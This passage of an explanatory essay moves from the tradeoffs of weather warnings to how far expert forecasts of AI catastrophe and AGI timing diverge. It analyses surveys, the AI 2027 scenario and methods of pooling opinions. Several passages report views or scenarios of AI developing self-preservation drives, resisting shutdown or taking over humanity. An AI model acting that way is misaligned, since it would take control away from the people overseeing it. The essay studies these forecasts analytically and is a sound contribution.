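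Her forecasts of "40 percent" will then come true only (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.40) / 3 = 23 percent of the time. A city that works this out should ignore them and stay open every night, including the nights when 40 percent is the truth. Over three typical nights the average costs are:

| What the forecaster does | What the city does | Cost over three nights |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the true chance | Closes only at 40 percent | $11 million |
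| Always reports 40 percent | Believes her and always closes | $15 million |
| Always reports 40 percent | Ignores her and stays open | $14 million |

A vague warning is no better than an exaggerated one, because both leave the city unable to tell the dangerous nights from the others. If the forecaster says every night that heavy snow "is possible", nobody can accuse her of an error, but the city again knows only that the chance averages 23 percent, so it stays open and pays $14 million.

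The forecaster and the city don't need identical interests for her forecasts to be believable. If she wanted closures above a 20 percent chance and the city wanted them above 25, she would be tempted to exaggerate only when the chance was between the two. The city could trust her when she reported a 15 percent chance. Her interests move closer to the city's if her employer judges her by how well her probabilities match events, rather than by whether last night's storm arrived.

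A forecaster could also exaggerate sometimes without losing her audience. In this example, the city should keep following her warnings as long as she inflates fewer than three quarters of the 15 percent nights. The city could detect the exaggeration by keeping count, but it would need about 35 forecasts of "40 percent" to clearly distinguish a true rate of 23 percent from bad luck. One city may take many years to collect that many.

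### Before the outcome

The simplest protection is to state the chance of the null outcome in advance, as in "there is a 60 percent chance that we get only about an inch". Burgeno and Joslyn tested something close to this in 2023. Students who saw the probability of 6 inches or more trusted the forecasts slightly more than students who saw only a single figure (an average of 3.99 against 3.82) and made better decisions about closing. Their trust also suffered less from errors. By the study's estimates, a five-inch error multiplied the odds of a lower trust rating by about 1.8 for them and by about 2.2 for the single-figure group.

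The probabilities have to match how often the event happens. Half of the students in the first 2020 experiment also saw probabilities, but these made no significant difference to trust. In that experiment, 6 inches or more fell half the time, whatever the stated chance. For the students in 2023, Burgeno and Joslyn adjusted the probabilities to match the outcomes.

Agencies could also tell people how many null outcomes to expect under their own rules. National Weather Service (2016) slides for a workshop in Oneida County, New York, list the minimum confidence as 50 percent for a winter storm watch and 80 percent for a warning. If forecasters issue watches at the minimum and judge the odds well, about half the watches will not be followed by a storm. Residents who know this have less reason to feel deceived when a storm doesn't come.

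Forecasters can also announce when the next update will come and what might change it. In the staged plan for the snowy city, parents know the decision will come at five in the morning, so a cancelled closure looks like part of the plan. People seem ready to accept updates. In the 2023 experiment, students' own estimates followed Tuesday's forecast about ten times as closely as Monday's, so they treated the newer forecast as a replacement for the older one. But Burgeno and Joslyn did not test whether announcing an update beforehand protects trust when the forecast then falls.

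### After the outcome

After a storm misses, a forecaster can explain how close it came and what she got wrong. ECMWF did this for the January 2015 storm, comparing New York with Boston, giving the changing probabilities and admitting that its predicted track was generally too far west. Such an explanation is easier to believe if the agency published the odds beforehand. Otherwise it can sound like an excuse. Telling people how close the storm came may make them more careful next time, but Tinsley and colleagues did not measure whether it also protects trust in the forecaster. Support for Szatkowski's apology is only anecdotal, and neither of Burgeno and Joslyn's papers tested apologies.

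Even after a forecaster explains a missed forecast, people may still judge her by that one storm. Uccellini told reporters in 2015 that "you're only as good as your last forecast", as E&E News reported. In *Editorial comment*, the meteorologist Matt Lanza (2026) instead treats trust as cumulative. He thinks people should judge a forecaster by whether she is repeatedly wrong and how honestly she presents the risks. He was responding to people who had called that year's Thanksgiving storm a "bust", although it brought gusts of 50 to 65 miles per hour and cut power to nearly a million customers. He thinks nobody gets to decide what counts as a bust, except in obvious cases such as a forecast of 6 to 12 inches followed by 1 to 3. He also gives the audience some responsibility, because they can stop following people who hype every storm.

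Lanza's view fits the arithmetic of the two hurricane forecasters, but the experiments only partly support it. In 2020, each fictitious forecast provider either always or never changed its forecasts over six consecutive storms, and trust rose or fell significantly over the storms in only one of 24 such series. Students seemed to trust a changed forecast less without losing trust in its provider. Errors may affect trust for longer, since Burgeno and Joslyn cite earlier work in which trust stayed low well after accuracy had improved.

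People need to see a forecaster's record before they can base their trust on it. An agency could gather all its forecasts of about 40 percent and publish how many came true. If the forecaster is sound, about 20 out of 50 independent forecasts should come true, and anything from 13 to 27 would be unsurprising. Publishing this record would expose the shading in the cost-loss game and protect a forecaster who had been honest. Nobody in these experiments saw such a record, so its effect on trust is unknown. Students learned the outcome of each storm but had to remember the pattern themselves.

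Forecasters can build a local track record for snow, which threatens New York several times in most winters. Building one for Nankai Trough advisories would take centuries, so the Japanese agency has to rely on records of earthquakes elsewhere.

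## How split are expert views on advanced AI?

The Japanese agency can check its earthquake odds against records from elsewhere, but nobody can check forecasts of advanced AI against earlier cases. Specialists rely on argument, trends in what AI systems can do, and each other's opinions. They forecast both the year when AI will match the best human experts and the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. People in the field often call that chance p(doom).

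Experts' views on when advanced AI will arrive are largely separate from their views on how likely disaster is. In February 2026, before a private summit on threats to humanity's survival, 59 leaders in that field gave both a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work, and a probability of disaster. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities, but the correlation was only −0.25, so the date accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in the probabilities.

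### Two outlooks

The claim that experts fall into two camps draws largely on one survey. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and Field found two patterns in the answers. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and wanted slower progress.

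Correlated answers don't prove that there are two groups. The answers would also be correlated if opinion ran smoothly from unconcerned to alarmed, with most people near the middle. For the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, Field's respondents gave an average rating of 3.13, with a standard deviation of 1.19. If half had chosen 1 and half 5, the standard deviation would have been 2, so they were not divided between the extremes. Two milder groups at 2 and 4 would give a standard deviation of 1, so the data don't rule out that split.

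Academics averaged 3.27 on that statement and safety researchers 1.57, though there were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Respondents who were least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least worried. Field suggests that teaching people these ideas would help, but worry may also lead people to study the subject. Still, 77 percent of respondents thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

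None of the nine statements required a probability estimate, but *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats the two outlooks as a camp with a low p(doom) and a camp with a high one. The public guesses it lists don't divide neatly into two camps. They range from 0 for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, through about 50 percent for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists several more people between the extremes, including Elon Musk at around 20 percent and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10 to 25 percent. It also lists Hinton at 10 to 20 percent, well below the figure in the paper. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

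### Do the probabilities form two groups?

The most detailed data come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), encouraged them to persuade one another and rewarded accuracy. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. These medians show a large gap between the groups, but they don't show whether opinion within either group is split.

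One analysis plotted the published answers on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the probability by ten. Two of the 29 AI experts gave far lower figures than the rest, whose answers were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. The 88 superforecasters differed even more, with the highest estimate about 100 billion times the lowest.

Whether such answers have one mode or two depends on the scale. If answers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 100 percent, a third fall below 1 percent, a third between 1 and 10, and a third above 10. The median is 10^−1.5, or about 3 percent, which matches the experts' median. On an ordinary percentage scale, the same answers have one peak near zero and a long tail.

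A different scale can produce a second peak. Suppose people's log-odds,

log₁₀[p / (1 − p)],

are spread evenly from −4 to 4, so that the most confident people on each side give odds of 10,000 to 1. About a quarter of them would put the probability below 1 percent and another quarter above 99 percent. A chart of percentages would show two tall peaks with a valley between them, although nothing separates the two sides on the log-odds scale. The percentage scale matters for the cost-loss rule, because the threshold for acting is a percentage. Log-odds are a better measure of how much evidence it would take to bring two people together.

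Two peaks can also appear by chance. Bertossa and colleagues found them in a fifth of 50-member ensembles drawn from a single-peaked distribution, and a sample of 29 experts is even smaller. The tournament therefore gives good evidence that the forecasts are widely spread, but not that they have two peaks.

The 59 safety leaders come closer to a split. They estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause. The median answer was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent. The most common range was 20 to 29 percent, with a smaller cluster at 50 percent and above, and nine people answered 70 percent or more. The smaller cluster may be real, but it could also reflect a preference for round numbers such as 50 or disagreement about what "disempowerment" means. One respondent put extinction below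 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. The lowest answer was 5 percent, which is unsurprising at a summit for people who work on these dangers professionally.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people whom the organisers brought together because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12 percent. Choosing participants this way is useful for studying an argument, but it can't show how many experts are on each side or in between.

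Past accuracy doesn't show which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the 2022 forecasts with outcomes on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. Accuracy on questions a few years ahead may also be a poor guide to accuracy on extinction by 2100.

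### Who answers, and what they are asked

The largest of these surveys, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), covers 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, so it avoids the problem of asking only committed people. They saw one of several versions of a question about the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the version.

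Only 15 percent of those invited took part, so worried researchers might have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent. This is good evidence against the claim that activists inflated the figure, but the figure may still be unreliable, because people who have hardly considered a question may pick 5 percent because it sounds small.

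The 2022 tournament also showed how much question wording can affect forecasts. When the organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, it was 1 in 30 million. Experts are probably less sensitive to wording than the public, but that doesn't make a difference between 2 and 5 percent in separate surveys meaningful.

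Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May and June 2026. The question defined a catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10 percent of people within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10 percent chance if progress is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Some of the disagreement about catastrophe is disagreement about how fast AI will progress, and asking separately about slow and rapid progress removes that part.

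*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher estimates from 272 experts, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies add no new safeguards. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5 percent.

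Much of the difference comes from how the panels defined a catastrophe. For Saeri's panel, it could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to, say, democracy. The Institute's panel also considered a smaller event, AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one in four chance by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15 percent by 2031, within the range that Saeri's panel gave for its worst risks. The thresholds still differ, but the two panels seem much closer than "10 percent in five years" and "2 percent by 2100" suggest.

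| Respondents | Outcome | Deadline | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38 percent |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3 percent |
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment through AI | Varied | Median 5 or 10 percent |
| 59 safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | Median 25 percent |
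| Institute's expert panel, mid-2026 | AI kills more than 10 percent of people in five years | 2100 | Median 2 percent if progress is slow, 10 if rapid |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2030 | Mean of 21.5 percent for the most likely risk |

Saeri and colleagues published only averages, which don't show whether the experts were split. Ten experts who all say 20 percent have the same average as five who say 0 and five who say 40. The study's method also narrowed disagreement, because the experts saw each other's ratings after each round and could revise their own.

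### Which premises divide them

Surveys show how far apart people's views are but rarely explain why. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) traced the reasoning of guests in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman interview podcast, up to March 2026. They used several language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which the two arguments differed. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no objection to 196.

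On existential risk, 40 percent of the underlying disagreements were about causes and effects, such as whether a certain safeguard would work, and 26 percent were about forecasts. Another 19 percent were about current facts, although such facts made up 39 percent of the premises. Only 11 percent were about values. Koçak and colleagues found that values and definitions played a larger part in arguments about whether AI companions can replace human relationships.

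Their comparison of LeCun with Yampolskiy is an example. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the present state of the technology. LeCun expects superhuman AI to emerge gradually, and thinks that many good AI systems would be able to contain a bad one, as spam filters contain spam. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and argues that an existential disaster allows no second attempt. The crux is whether people will be able to recover from serious failures. LeCun's comparison with earlier technologies depends on this, because a long record of fixing problems afterwards is reassuring only if the failures of advanced AI can also be fixed.

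Of 209 conclusions on existential risk in the podcast data, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and only 16 neutral. The split looks bimodal, but the categories record only the direction of an opinion, not its strength. Two guests who both see a 10 percent chance of extinction would be put in opposite categories if one finds it alarming and the other tolerable. Podcast guests also often have strong views, and what they say in public may not be their private reasoning.

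### When will AI match the best experts?

One of the main disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy is about how fast AI will advance, the subject of the other forecast. Forecasts of speed also vary widely, partly because they depend on the milestone. Some researchers in the 2023 survey forecast when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others forecast when machines could fully automate every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, although the two milestones sound nearly the same.

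The most recent large panel gave middling dates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May 2026 saw an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it comes by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. The definition required AI to outperform a strong professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be after it arrives.

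Such indirect questions are easy to misreport. The Institute first presented one 2025 result as a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. It corrected the wording after commenters on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that experts had guessed what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. An expert might answer 23 percent because they see a 23 percent chance of a breakthrough that everyone will recognise, or because they are certain of a confusing outcome that 23 percent of the panel will call rapid.

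People with the shortest timelines expect AI to speed up its own development. In May, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more in *Automating AI Research*. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the forecast of the AI Futures Project, a small research group. All of its contributors think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress substantially. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

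Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected other changes of mind that month. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) by 2030. Christiano thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. But Mowshowitz also included a section on the many sceptics. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance that AI would speed up its own progress enough to surpass every human expert before 2029.

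| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers alone preferable to the best human team | Likely in 2027 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI can build its own successor | At least 60 percent by the end of 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| 59 safety leaders, February 2026 | AI able to do over 90 percent of 2025 jobs | Median 2033 |
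| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047 |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050 |

These dates don't form two clusters, and they aren't all forecasts of the same event. Some are compatible, since AI could replace researchers years before it drives every lorry. Erdil and the AI Futures Project do disagree, because they give very different odds for the same chain of events in the next few years.

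Individual experts are also unsure. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put the 10th percentile for superintelligence at 2027 and the 90th at 2195. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts. The rest is presumably each expert's own uncertainty, which a list of medians doesn't show.

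#### One assumption, two decades

Much of the spread in forecast dates comes from how people extend a single trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. This "time horizon" has repeatedly doubled. Forecasters disagree about whether later doublings will come faster or more slowly.

Suppose AI needs ten more doublings to reach some milestone and the next one takes six months. If each doubling takes g times as long as the one before, the total wait in months is

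6 × (g¹⁰ − 1) / (g − 1)

Suppose a milestone is ten doublings away and the first takes six months. If every doubling takes six months, the wait is 60 months. If each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before, the wait is about 32 months, and if each takes 15% more, it is about 122. It is hard to tell these cases apart from a few past doublings, so people who accept the same measurements can expect the milestone in under three years or in about ten.

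The effect on a real model is larger. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this kind of assumption in the AI Futures Project's model could move full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. That model has 33 parameters, while METR's has eight. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged the same weakness and began to use other evidence, such as how much AI speeds up programmers at leading companies.

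Recent measurements support the earlier dates, at least in the short run. In the spring survey, the median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes an earlier group that expected fast progress. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate, which supports their view of the pace of progress over one year but doesn't test their view of the danger.

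### *AI 2027* and its date

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The story then splits into one ending where the race between companies and countries continues and AI kills humanity, and another where a slowdown lets people keep control.

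Many readers took the year in the title as the authors' central forecast, much as people take the centre line of a hurricane cone as the storm's path. The title gave only the year that Kokotajlo considered most likely for AGI when the scenario appeared. His median was 2028, and some of his co-authors expected AGI later still. Both of his figures can be accurate, because a distribution with a long tail of late dates peaks before its median.

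Kokotajlo's record encouraged people to take the date seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that his 2021 scenario, written before ChatGPT existed, got a great deal right about AI. The scenario also wrongly predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027*, so this is not an outside judgement.

In its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), AI Futures Project put full automation of coding three to five years later than it had in the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because it now assumed that AI would speed up research less beforehand. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to 75 percent.

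From then on the estimates moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", AI that a company would lay off its human programmers rather than stop using for programming, from late 2029 to mid 2028. The August update moved the estimates slightly earlier again. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused some 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. The group now also put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

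A reader who followed only the headlines would have seen 2027, then a date near the end of the decade, then 2027 again, much as Joaquin's forecast track went from a miss to a hit and back. The milestones also changed, from superintelligence to automated coding to automated research. Three moves in a row towards earlier dates are only weak evidence that the group responded too slowly to new information, because if earlier and later revisions were equally likely, three earlier ones in a row would happen one time in eight.

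### How the forecasts reached governments

Officials have mostly seen these opinions in condensed form. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It gave no date or probability, so someone who thought extinction 2 percent likely and someone who thought it 90 percent likely could both sign it. That made the statement an effective warning, but it didn't help governments judge how much to spend.

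In May 2025, a few weeks after the scenario *AI 2027* appeared, US vice president JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. *AI 2027* is a story with dates and characters, which makes it easier to remember than a survey of 2,778 researchers. But it describes two endings out of the many futures its writers thought possible, and gives no odds for either.

Governments commissioned an official summary, the International AI Safety Report, after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. A large team of experts writes it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The January 2025 edition reports that some experts think it implausible that humans will lose control of AI, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This range is more useful to a policymaker than a single average, though the report doesn't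 give the number of experts who hold each view.

According to Axios, the team judged in the 2026 edition that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Yampolskiy and LeCun could both accept that, because they disagree about future systems. An official would be mistaken to read the judgement as a forecast. It also goes out of date quickly, since the report came out in February, before the models that led the AI Futures Project to move its forecast dates earlier.

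Saeri and colleagues addressed policymakers more directly, arguing that under many risk-management frameworks, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years would count as "intolerable" and would probably trigger mandatory safeguards. That argument depends on their broad definition of catastrophe, which would include a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. A minister who heard only "10 percent" and "catastrophic" could easily think the panel had estimated the chance of human extinction.

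## Is a split panel of experts like a split ensemble?

If 10 of an ensemble's 50 members bring a hurricane ashore, the raw chance of landfall is 20 percent. That share can be treated as a probability because forecasting centres try to build ensembles whose members are all about equally likely to be right. Nobody selects expert panels that way, so if 10 of 50 experts expect an AI catastrophe, that share measures only opinion, and the chance of a catastrophe could be almost anything.

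### Who ends up on a panel

An ensemble's members start out about equally plausible, and none of them depends on what the others predict. Experts mostly pick themselves, by answering a survey or going to a summit. They also read one another, share employers and teachers, and know which opinions their colleagues respect, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ and all the experts are equally accurate, the average of n experts is only as reliable as the average of

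n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 50 experts and a correlation of 0.3, that is 3.2. Adding another 50 experts raises it to 3.3.

Collections of models have similar problems. Climate scientists often treat the output of several institutes' models as an ensemble, although nobody chose the models as a representative sample of what could be true. Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson (2016), in *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation*, argue that planners should not accept such output uncritically and that expert judgement should play a central part. They draw on the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. In 2013 the IPCC judged it only "likely", a term it defines as a probability of at least 66 percent, that the actual global temperature would fall in a range that held about 90 percent of the models' results.

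A panel of AI experts is more like such a collection, or like the rival models for Hurricane Joaquin, than like the 51 members of one centre's ensemble. The number of experts on each side is therefore only weak evidence of which side is right.

### Checking the odds

A weather centre can check its probabilities against thousands of past cases and correct the next forecast. Experts' probabilities of an AI catastrophe cannot be corrected this way, because the kind of catastrophe they fear would happen at most once.

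A partial substitute is to test the experts on other questions. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's Classical Model, each expert gives a range for the quantity of interest and for a set of quantities whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. The organisers check whether the truth falls inside an expert's 90 percent ranges about nine times in ten, and whether the ranges are narrow enough to be informative. They then give more weight to the experts who did well. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe the method as a key aid to decisions during the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and cite 33 professional studies since 2006 on which researchers had tested its performance.

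Test questions for AI experts would have to resemble the question being forecast, and questions about next year's benchmark scores do not. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* distinguishes topics on which experts know enough to make predictions from topics on which nobody does. The pace of AI progress is probably the first kind of topic, at least over a year or two. The chance of extinction by 2100 may be the second kind, which is roughly what Hinton meant by "a wild guess".

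### A null outcome with no date

Everybody in South Carolina could see by the end of September 2025 that Imelda had missed the state, whereas an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened yet may still happen.

Suppose one group of experts gives a catastrophe a 50 percent chance by 2100, another gives it 1 percent, and both assume a constant annual risk over the 74 years from 2026. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 0.91 on the first view and 0.999 on the second, which favours the second group by only about 1.1 to 1. If the first group thinks the danger begins only when AI surpasses human experts, quiet years before that point are no evidence, but evidence could accumulate quickly afterwards.

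This makes it easy for either side to be unfair. A sceptic can treat every quiet year as a failed prediction, and a worried expert can keep postponing the date. If experts say how the risk is spread over time, as well as the total by 2100, others have a way to tell an honest delay from an excuse.

### Warnings that change the outcome

Evacuating a coast doesn't change where a hurricane makes landfall, so a landfall forecast can be checked however many people act on it. A warning about AI, however, may lead companies to test their systems more carefully or governments to restrict them. If no disaster follows, that may be because the warning worked.

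The year 2000 computer problem shows how hard it is to settle such a disagreement afterwards. Many programs stored years as two digits, so 2000 would look like 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies worldwide spent $300 billion or more finding and repairing the faults. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. There were some failures, including the loss of processing for American spy satellite data and wrong Down's syndrome risk results for about 150 pregnant women in the Sheffield area of England, but nothing like the collapse of power or banking that some had predicted.

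Critics concluded that the world had wasted much of the money. Their best evidence is that countries such as Italy and South Korea started late, spent far less and had hardly more trouble. Defenders reply that programmers found real faults during the repairs, that countries which relied less on computers had less to fix, and that some of those countries received corrected software from foreign suppliers. The repairs surely prevented many failures, but the comparison between countries suggests that many other repairs could have waited until something broke.

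The absence of a disaster is weak evidence about which experts were right, especially if people took precautions. Suppose worried experts give a disaster a 50 percent chance without precautions and 5 percent with them, while sceptics say 1 percent either way. If no disaster happens, the evidence favours the sceptics by 0.99/0.50, or about 2 to 1, without precautions, but only by 0.99/0.95, or 1.04 to 1, with them. Cases where people did little, such as Italy in 1999, are therefore the informative ones, but a worldwide AI catastrophe would leave no comparison group.

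Forecasters can at least state the condition their forecast depends on. Saeri's panel did this by estimating the risks if nobody adds new safeguards, though nobody can check that forecast once the safeguards exist. Warnings could also make things worse, for example if a government hears that AI will be dangerously powerful and decides it must be the first to build it.

### Two ways to pool a split panel

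Officials often want one number anyway. Suppose half a panel puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and the other half at 50 percent. Pooling means combining such judgements by a formula, and the simplest formula is the average:

(1 + 50) / 2 = 25.5 percent

Another popular method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. One percent is odds of 1 to 99, and 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives

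√(1/99 × 1/1) ≈ 0.10

or about 1 to 10, which is a probability of about 9 percent. The two methods differ by a factor of nearly three, and nobody on the panel holds either view. Both are a little like the 8.6 inches of snow that no ensemble member predicted.

Both also depend on which experts the organisers invited. If they had invited four worried experts for every sceptic, the average would be 40 percent, although nothing about AI would have changed.

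The average is the right choice if one group has the correct model of the problem, the other group's answer adds nothing, and the official has no idea which is which. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a blog post, makes this case and also objects to the geometric mean. In its example, three experts consider three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different event 50 percent and the other two 25 percent. The geometric mean gives each event about 32.5 percent, so the three add up to about 97.5 percent instead of 100.

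The geometric mean also lets extreme answers dominate. If the sceptics said one in a million instead of 1 percent, the average would barely move, from 25.5 to 25 percent, but the geometric mean would fall from 9 percent to 0.1 percent. That sensitivity is useful if the sceptics know something decisive, which the average would barely reflect. It is a fault if they are overconfident, because the other half of the panel then has little effect on the result.

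The geometric mean has been slightly more accurate than the average on several hundred settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Those questions had many forecasters, who could see the same news and often one another's forecasts. Experts on AI risk who start from incompatible assumptions are in a different situation, so the average seems the safer default for them.

Neither formula is right when experts have separate evidence. The same post gives the example of two people who both begin at 50 percent, study independent evidence and both arrive at 25 percent. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the event, so their combined evidence is 9 to 1 against it and the combined probability is 10 percent, lower than either estimate. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the field, also covers working with a set of probabilities instead of one, which avoids having to choose a formula.

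### When one number is enough

The choice of formula matters less often than it seems. The cost-loss ratio of a precaution decides who would take it:

| Cost-loss ratio | Sceptics (1 percent) | Geometric mean (9 percent) | Average (25.5 percent) | Worried group (50 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Act | Act | Act | Act |
| 0.05 | Don't act | Act | Act | Act |
| 0.20 | Don't act | Don't act | Act | Act |
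| 0.40 | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act | Act |
| 0.60 | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |

When a precaution is very cheap or very expensive, the whole panel agrees on whether to take it, and pooling their forecasts is unnecessary. In between, one number is enough if the official has to decide once, now, and with no way of learning more. Expected loss is proportional to probability, so an even chance that the true figure is 1 or 50 percent leads to the same expected loss as an agreed figure of 25.5 percent.

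The split matters when further evidence could show which group is right. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a precaution that prevents it would cost 20. At 25.5 percent the official should pay the 20. Now suppose that a study costing 2 could reveal which group is right before the deadline. If the worried group is right, the official takes the precaution, and if the sceptics are right, she accepts an expected loss of 1. The average cost is

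2 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 1 = 12.5

which is well below 20. If every expert had said 25.5 percent because they all thought the matter was down to chance, the same study would have found nothing and wasted the 2 units. A report that gives only "25.5 percent" hides the difference between these two situations.

Real studies are less decisive. If this one identified the right group only 80 percent of the time, the average cost would be 17.4, and at 70 percent the study would barely be worth doing. The result also has to arrive while the precaution still works, as with the morning's snow forecast. And the two groups must predict different observations before the catastrophe, or no study can show beforehand which is right. A record of serious AI failures and how they ended would bear on the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy.

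### How people react to conflicting experts

An official could also publish a range, "between 1 and 50 percent". It suggests that the experts agree but are unsure, and there is some evidence that people prefer this wording.

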